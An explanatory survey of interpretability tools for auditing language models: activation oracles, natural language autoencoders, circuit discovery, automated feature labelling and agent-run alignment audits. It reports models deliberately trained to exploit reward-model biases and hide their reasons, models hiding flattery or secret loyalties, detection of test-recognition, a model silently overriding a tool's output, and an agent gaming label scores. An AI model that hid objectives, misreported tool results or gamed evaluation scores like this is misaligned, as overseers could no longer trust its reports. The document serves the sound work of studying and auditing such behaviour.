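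LatentQA instead trains the second model to answer questions. In one training example, a user tells an assistant to include a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The second model receives activations from the conversation, but not the instruction, and has to predict how the assistant will engage the user. The instruction determines the answer, so nobody has to label the activations by hand.

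In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post by researchers who tested them, reports about a million training examples. Some 60,000 are question-and-answer pairs, 300,000 train the oracle to give the contents of a system prompt, and 600,000 train it to give the words before or after a position in a document.

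An oracle lets the operator ask about a specific property, but the question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by about 10 points. For example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" produced different results. One oracle gave a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a refusal involving electronic locks. The researchers used a minimal training recipe with one narrow dataset, so better oracles may be less sensitive to wording.

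It is also hard to tell where a correct answer comes from. The activation may contain a record of the input text, which the operator already has, and the oracle may supply the rest from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama-3.1 8B trained to read activations averaged 64% over six tasks, as did the ordinary model given only the text. With Ministral, the text-only version did better, 68% to 61%.

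The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations. On most of the tasks, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as reading the activations directly. When a verbaliser stored facts that the target model didn't, its answers often came from those stored facts. An auditor checking whether a model has learned something dangerous could therefore get an answer about the verbaliser instead.

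*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the blog post, reports this problem with Chinese models and censored topics, where the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers. The oracle even answered more readily when the researchers removed the activations. It did better on the narrower task of predicting the next and previous tokens in a model's reasoning. It scored 0.38 and 0.45 (out of 1), compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for a language model that saw the same tokens as text, so the activations do add some information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* modestly reduced false and vague answers by training on the target model's own outputs and on questions that can't be answered by reconstructing the text.

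### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the problem of leading questions because it describes activations without being asked a question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser describes each activation in text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried a lot of information about it.

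The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. Software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, suitably scaled, and the verbaliser writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one being read. It processes $z$, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Both models train to reduce the average squared error

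$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to length 1.

This training is unstable if it starts from plain copies, because a language model has never been given one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word and responds with nonsense. So the researchers begin with a warm start, for which they cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the model's processing, and the researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness".

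The next stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. Descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards, and training makes the verbaliser more likely to write similar ones. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's word choices close to those it learned at the start, which helps keep the text readable.

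The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

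These formulas don't require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early runs without a warm start, some descriptions did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

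### The tool call that returned 492

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The transcript doesn't show why. The model might have worked out the answer before it called the tool, or checked the result afterwards and silently corrected it. It might also have set out to mislead the user about what the tool returned.

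Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA over the transcript. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to that answer when it replied. The descriptions also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model was registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive.

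They then built an attribution graph using features from sparse autoencoders. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before any tool call. Both this stored result and the tool's output contributed to the model's answer, but the stored result contributed more. The graph supported the hypothesis that the text had suggested.

This is good evidence about where 491 came from, since the two tools work differently and are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. The graph doesn't settle the question of deception, however. That conclusion depends on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, and a verbaliser can leave things out. It would take a separate experiment to test it, for example one that changes what the system prompt says about tool results. (In this test, the prompt presented them as hidden from the user but told the model to report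 accurately.)

### False details and more reliable themes

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false statements that may seem plausible. To measure how often, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim about the text. For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention.

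Most false claims were like this one, wrong in the specifics but related to the subject. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the MATS research programme in summer 2026, found that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for other details. An operator who trusts a single name or quotation from a description will usually be wrong.

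With more training, the FVE rose but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't cause the confabulation. It also means that a higher FVE doesn't make a description more trustworthy.

Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more often true. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be much help in judging any single claim.

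All these checks test claims about the input. Haiku could mark the claim about the Korean source as false because it had the text. There is no such record for checking a claim that the model is planning to end a line with "rabbit". The rules of thumb may also work for claims like this, but nobody has shown that they do, and there are reasons to doubt it. The warm start trains the verbaliser on summaries of text, not on verified accounts of computation. Repetition may also be weaker evidence, because neighbouring activations are similar and a verbaliser that misreads one may misread the next ten in the same way.

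### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

Training an NLA rewards text from which the reconstructor can identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that text can do this without describing the activation correctly. For example, a library's shelf number is enough to find a book but contains almost no information about its plot.

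The MATS study tested how far the two can come apart. Its authors trained two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. For one, Claude wrote the usual warm-start summaries. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the NLAs' descriptions:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
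|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA trained on falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although nearly everything it wrote was untrue. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that truthfulness stayed flat. The two teams used different models and graders, which may explain the difference.

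The false descriptions still contained some true information, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. The paragraph about the last word matters most for reconstruction, and an NLA trained only on such paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used a small model and one fifth of the usual training documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, but its descriptions contained far more true claims, so these percentages don't apply to larger models. They do show that the FVE can't establish that a description is true.

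In another experiment, the authors added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions have limited space, and a sentence that never changes can't help tell activations apart. So training removes useless statements, but it can keep false ones that vary with the input.

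*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims made by a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Changing a specific claim to a false alternative made the reconstruction worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject more than on particular facts. This fits the finding that themes are more reliable than details.

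### Tests on hidden reasoning

An operator usually wants an NLA to reveal something that isn't in the transcript. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether three released NLAs, for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, could do this in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?* They gave the models about 900 school competition problems, told them to answer immediately, and read the NLA's description of the activation at the last token before the answer.

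Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For those 45, the description mentioned the answer 84% of the time but singled it out from other numbers only 42% of the time. 16% of these descriptions looked like a chain of reasoning, compared with only one of the 78 descriptions before wrong answers. Llama's results were similar and Qwen's were much worse.

Hu and Greenblatt also compared the reconstructions with a constant guess, the average activation over their problems. The average was closer to the real activations than the reconstructions from Qwen's NLA were. For versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, it was closer than those from all three NLAs. These results are compatible with a high FVE on ordinary text, because FVE depends on how much the activations vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NLA's mean squared error is 0.3 and activations from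 all kinds of text have a variance of 1.0, which gives an FVE of 0.7. If activations from the soup problems have a variance of only 0.1, the same error gives an FVE of $1 - 0.3/0.1 = -2$. An NLA that is good at distinguishing a recipe from a legal contract can therefore still be poor at distinguishing two sums.

Even the apparent reasoning in the descriptions may have been the verbaliser's guesswork. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions after seeing only the problem, and the best of ten allowed as good a reconstruction as the verbaliser's real description. A verbaliser that recovers the problem from the activation could make up a plausible method in the same way. Hu and Greenblatt point out, though, that these models may do little hidden reasoning, in which case the verbaliser had little to find.

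*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Bazzani and Mossing did the work with Anthropic, so their tests are not independent. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the questions, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. The NLA therefore revealed information that was in the model's activations but not in its answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an operator with access to a stronger model might not have needed the NLA for this.

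They also found that after the first 100 of 500 training steps, descriptions became worse at indicating the period of a book or the method for a maths problem, though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims for a further 50 steps made descriptions substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied such a reward throughout training, the NLA learned to write vague descriptions instead.

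Questions about causes are harder still. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. They knew the answer because they had already run the edited prompt. Agents that could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that only read the transcript, across two target models and three families of agents.

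The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never included whether one caused the other. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, jaisood reached a similar conclusion from a small test of NLAs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues mostly studied simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may be more useful for deliberate misbehaviour. Until a test shows this, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence".

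### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Developers learn less from a safety test if the model recognises it as a test and changes its behaviour. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for such suspicions that Opus 4.6 had not written down.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They flagged a transcript if a grader, also a language model, judged that at least one description referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

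The comparison transcripts came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding assistant. The method flagged 2 of 50 (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on the company's website.

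A rate of 26% is clearly above these controls, but 6% may not be, because 2 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

The researchers also tested whether the measured rate changed when they changed the conditions. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. After Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the changes were within noise.

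This is reasonable evidence that the measurement tracks something real, but it could also partly reflect the prompt's text. A description such as "consistent with swebench task format" may reflect a recognisable style of problem rather than the model's suspicion. The grader was supposed to ignore descriptions that only mentioned a task's format, but the researchers found this difficult to get right. Rewriting a prompt doesn't separate the two explanations, because it removes both the recognisable style and any reason for suspicion.

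Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the percentages are not calibrated. The rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description independently had a 0.5% chance of mentioning an evaluation, sampling 10 tokens from each transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts, 50 tokens would flag 22%, and 200 would flag 63%. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model gives a 20% probability to being tested, or that it recognises the test in a fifth of cases.

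The method can also miss obvious cases. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The sample was only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The rate of flagged transcripts is therefore useful for comparing versions of a test if the sampling stays the same, but not for estimating how often a model recognises that it is being tested.

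### Reading or guessing

The main theoretical objection to NLAs is that the verbaliser is itself a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to produce a given phrase, and it may add information that the activation doesn't contain. For example, given traces of "Dallas" and "capital", it could use geography learned in training to write that the model is thinking of Texas. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder applies a much simpler operation, so it has less capacity to add such information.

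Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer several replies. The verbaliser receives one activation instead of the whole text, so it has less material for further inferences, and it receives no question that might suggest an answer. Because training rewards a full account of the activation, the verbaliser may report honestly even when the target model would not. It might also read information that the target model stores in a nonlinear form, which probes and sparse autoencoders can miss.

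The point about questions is convincing because wording affects oracles so much. The first reply is weaker than it seems, because a single activation can contain much of the text. Li and colleagues reconstructed enough of the prompt from one activation to match Patchscopes on about half of their tasks. The argument about honesty is also doubtful, since the MATS study shows that the same training can reward false descriptions.

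A more speculative worry is that some information can't be put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, so it might share this inability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know how serious the limit is, but say it doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because an auditor wouldn't normally notice what the NLA had left out. Auditing contests are more informative because their organisers know what the auditor should find.

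An NLA can also miss information because of the layer it reads. In a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in its reward system, an NLA that read a layer just before the middle mentioned these errors, but NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLA activations from 28 layers at once, which made it better at reporting content from early layers. If an NLA reads only one layer, its failure to mention a subject is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

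### Working with a description

Anthropic advises reading NLA output for themes and confirming important findings with another method. An operator should generate descriptions at several neighbouring tokens and set aside names, quotations and numbers that appear only once. The operator can check any claim about the input against the prompt, and can also prompt a language model for a conclusion based on the transcript alone. If that conclusion matches the one drawn from the NLA output, the NLA has added little. A repeated theme that the transcript doesn't suggest deserves more attention.

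If such a theme seems important, the operator can test it by editing the description. The reconstructor converts the original and edited text into activations, and the difference between them gives a direction for steering the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the carrot poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the new-line token. With strong enough steering, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

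In that experiment, putting "mouse" into a description may just have made the model more likely to write the word. The researchers avoided this problem in another test. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered in a random direction. The edit contained no numbers to copy, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

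## Who can operate the tools, and what can be automated

The operator of a verbaliser does not have to label features, but still has to decide which activations to read and how much of its output text to believe. Tracing a prompt or analysing a circuit requires more decisions. The operator chooses a prompt, and often a second one for contrast, picks a layer, labels features, groups related ones, and judges when the analysis is finished.

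Few studies measure how well people other than a tool's makers handle these decisions. The mistakes described below are therefore ones that experts and AI agents have made, or that are easy to make with these methods. There are no good figures for how often beginners make them.

### Choosing prompts and layers

Automated searches for a circuit usually compare the model's activations on two prompts, a clean one and an altered one with a different answer. EAP, for example, estimates the importance of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

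$$s_{u\to v} = (x_u - x'_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}.$$

Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the activations of $u$ on the clean and the altered prompt, and the derivative measures how the task score $\mathcal{L}$ responds to small changes in the input to $v$. The subtraction works token by token, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens. A beginner might pair "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Burkina Faso is". The software would subtract the activation for part of a country's name from the activation for "is", and the resulting circuit would partly reflect this misalignment. A paraphrase that keeps the same answer doesn't work either, because the user would learn almost nothing about what determines the answer.

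Researchers already have well-formed prompt pairs for standard tasks such as the names task, but someone who starts with a spreadsheet of questions and answers has to construct them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "practical bottleneck" that has kept circuit discovery mostly to those standard tasks. The paper's library, CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, automates much of the work. The user writes a template such as "The capital of {country} is", and the software fills it in from the dataset and discards pairs of unequal length. If the user has no altered prompts, the software can create them, for example by swapping a named person or place for another of the same type, or switch to one of two search methods that need only clean prompts.

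CircuitKIT can also grade a dataset green, yellow or red before searching for a circuit. It checks, among other things, whether each answer is a single token and whether the model gets enough of the questions right. A few lines of code then run the search, score the circuit it finds on up to six measures, and use that circuit to prune or fine-tune the model.

These checks catch badly formed pairs, but not pairs whose contrast doesn't fit the user's question. Pairing "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Japan is" should reveal components that process the country. To find components that detect a question about capitals, the user would need to pair the first prompt with something like "The currency of France is".

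The user also has to choose a search method and interpret its scores. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on the names task in GPT-2 Small, and compared the 15 highest-scoring components from each with 15 attention heads from the published circuit:

| Method | Score with the rest pushed towards altered-prompt activations | Score with the rest set to zero | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
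| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

In this table, CD-T does well on both scores but finds none of the published heads, and EAP-GP looks perfect or poor depending on how the software disables the rest of the model. A beginner who ran one method and read one score could therefore reach a very different conclusion from someone who picked another method or score. The comparison is unfair to ACDC, which normally sets its own circuit size.

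Circuit searches score all layers at once, so the user doesn't have to pick one. For a standard SAE or NLA, someone has to choose the layer before training. A beginner who finds nothing at an unsuitable layer may wrongly conclude that the concept is absent from the network.

### Labelling features automatically

Labelling is the most automated step, because a dictionary can contain millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this automation works.

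The software first runs a large sample of text through the model and records where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which was too few for some features. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer were never active, so the software had no examples to base their labels on.

For each remaining feature, the software gives a language model some of the passages that activate the feature, and the model writes a short description of what they have in common. In this case, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed.

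A language model then uses the label to predict activity in other passages. In a detection test, it is given several passages and identifies which ones activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, it is given passages with certain tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting is correct. Another test takes less compute, using a small embedding model to check whether the label's text is more similar to activating passages than to others. In the older method, a model predicted the exact strength at every token, which took more compute and usually relied heavily on the strongest examples.

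A beginner who labels features by hand is likely to read only the examples that activate each feature most strongly. Automated labelling can have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on those examples were concise and specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to mean anything.

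### Where the label scores mislead

A label can score well even if it is too broad. If a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word bank" may still do well in fuzzing, which mostly tests whether the label picks out the right token. It should do worse in detection if the test includes passages about money that contain the word, so it helps to look at both scores.

All three tests compare the label with the input, so they don't suit features best understood from the output, such as one that makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation. Paulo and colleagues propose scoring such a feature by whether a language model can connect its label with text the target model writes while the feature is turned up.

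Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, hand-checked 50 labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used labelling library, and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

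They then built an agent that could test its hypotheses on new sentences and steer the model, and asked human interpretability researchers to label the same features with similar tools. On 27 features, the average scores were:

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
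| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the fault lies in these scores, which, taken literally, mean that experts are worse at labelling than a single request to a language model. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% in detection. The human label scored 59%, though it also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. If the longer label is correct, a careful reader should do at least as well with it as with the shorter one, so the scoring model probably applied it badly.

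That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The experts wrote their labels to meet the study's criteria, such as covering edge cases and effects on the output, which don't count toward the scores. Some of the human labels may also have been wrong. The result is weak evidence about how well experts label features, but better evidence that a high score doesn't identify the label a person would find most useful.

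This matters more when an agent can see the scores and try to raise them. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once reworded a label 45 times for a gain of about 2%, without investigating the feature further. It also rarely used its steering tool, which could have revealed features that act on the output, because the scores didn't reward finding them. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

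Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report a clearer benefit in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, checks the label against them, and revises it up to four times. A revised label ranked first on 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

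However, these comparisons compare one original label with several revisions. If there are four revisions and all five labels are equally good, a revision will come first 80% of the time by chance, so the win rates alone are poor evidence that revising helps. Individual examples are more convincing. One feature's original label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent discovered that the feature responds to informal French.

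### Grouping components and knowing when to stop

Beginners may group features or attention heads because their labels sound alike, but two heads that both attend to names could have opposite effects on the answer. Software can propose groups, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check them without an expert's opinion. The researchers swapped the weights of two attention heads and measured how much the model's output changed. If the heads have the same function, the swap should make little difference.

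They used these measurements to calculate a score between −1 and 1, which is higher when heads resemble others in their own group more than heads in other groups. On five tasks, random groups averaged −0.28 to −0.18, groups proposed by Claude Opus 4.1 averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and groups from published papers scored 0.02 to 0.21. Claude's groups scored higher than random ones on every task but, on average, lower than the published ones. Even the published groups scored low, which suggests that some of these circuits don't divide neatly into groups.

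Knowing when to stop is harder to automate. Agents, like people, can settle for the first explanation that sounds right, but they can also continue for too long. In several of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent found a correct label, kept refining it, and ended with a worse one. Fixed limits keep the cost down but don't show whether an explanation is good enough. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can stop early if the best label has stabilised and no new counterexamples appear, which is closer to what an expert would do, but it still depends on the agent looking for the right counterexamples.

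### AI agents that explain circuits

Researchers gave agents a larger share of the work in several 2026 tests. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain what each component did. The agent could use the logit lens, look at attention patterns, and copy activations between prompts it designed. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

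The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in a single pass. Being able to design experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure.

Agreement with published work was a poor test. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the names task without giving it any results, it listed the individual heads and their functions from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. Its accuracy fell sharply once random noise made up more than 70% of the results, so it wasn't relying only on memory. The published explanations were also questionable. Researchers had described one head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42%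 of the time.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers built to implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. The agent received each circuit without an explanation. For each component, it made observations, proposed a hypothesis, and wrote code to test it with an intervention. If the test refuted the hypothesis, it tried again, up to three times. The researchers scored four models in this role:

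| Model | Component's role category correct | Quality of role description (0 to 1) | Overall task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because there are only five categories and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models scored well below full marks.

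The main weakness was testing. In a sample of 17 components, hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always fitted the agent's observations, but the experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, though that alone wouldn't improve the experiments' design.

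Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, without a prescribed procedure, on 31 of the circuits. It ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the overall task about 77% of the time, as often as the structured agent did. A reader who saw only the final answers could not have known that 16 of them had no causal evidence behind them.

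Success on small artificial circuits also may not carry over to real models. On a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama-3 8B, human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations correct and none wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best at identifying tasks in the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for one that helped cause it.

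### Auditing contests

An auditing contest tests an operator on a whole investigation. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors try to find the flaw without knowing what it is.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues created a contest of this kind that several later studies have used. The target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to get high scores from its reward model, the system that rates its answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide its reason for doing so.

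Teams of human researchers did this audit first. Such contests can show whether a particular team succeeds, but they are a poor measure of operators' skill in general. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people can't repeat a contest once they know the answer, that auditors vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. An agent can repeat the audit as many times as needed because it starts each run without knowing the answer.

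Anthropic's 2025 agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the model's hidden objective in 13% of single runs. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this contest while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

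In that study, interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. But the SAE helped only when researchers had trained it on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the Oxford study, so it may have worked mainly as another way to search that data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training both an SAE and an NLA on general text without those documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original contest. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours.

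Agents with the NLA could find this root cause without training data. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help under any conditions. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped agents find the root cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

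Searching the pretraining data alone also worked well, and adding the NLA did not improve the results. Agents that could search only this data did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from later training, so they spent their time searching that data. When they had only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. A skilled operator might have thought to search both sets of data.

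The audit also depended on an expert choosing a layer before the agent started. The researchers trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, whereas NLAs at a later layer mentioned only particular biases. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not have earlier work to guide this choice. It is also unclear how much the NLA learned from the target's activations, because it started as a copy of the target and already had some knowledge of the Oxford study. Developers auditing their own models would have the same advantage, so the result can still be useful in practice.

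Testing on a single target gives little evidence about other flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalties, and taught them not to confess. They then had an agent try to identify each model's behaviour 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, allowing up to ten guesses per run. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which used another model to write varied prompts for the target.

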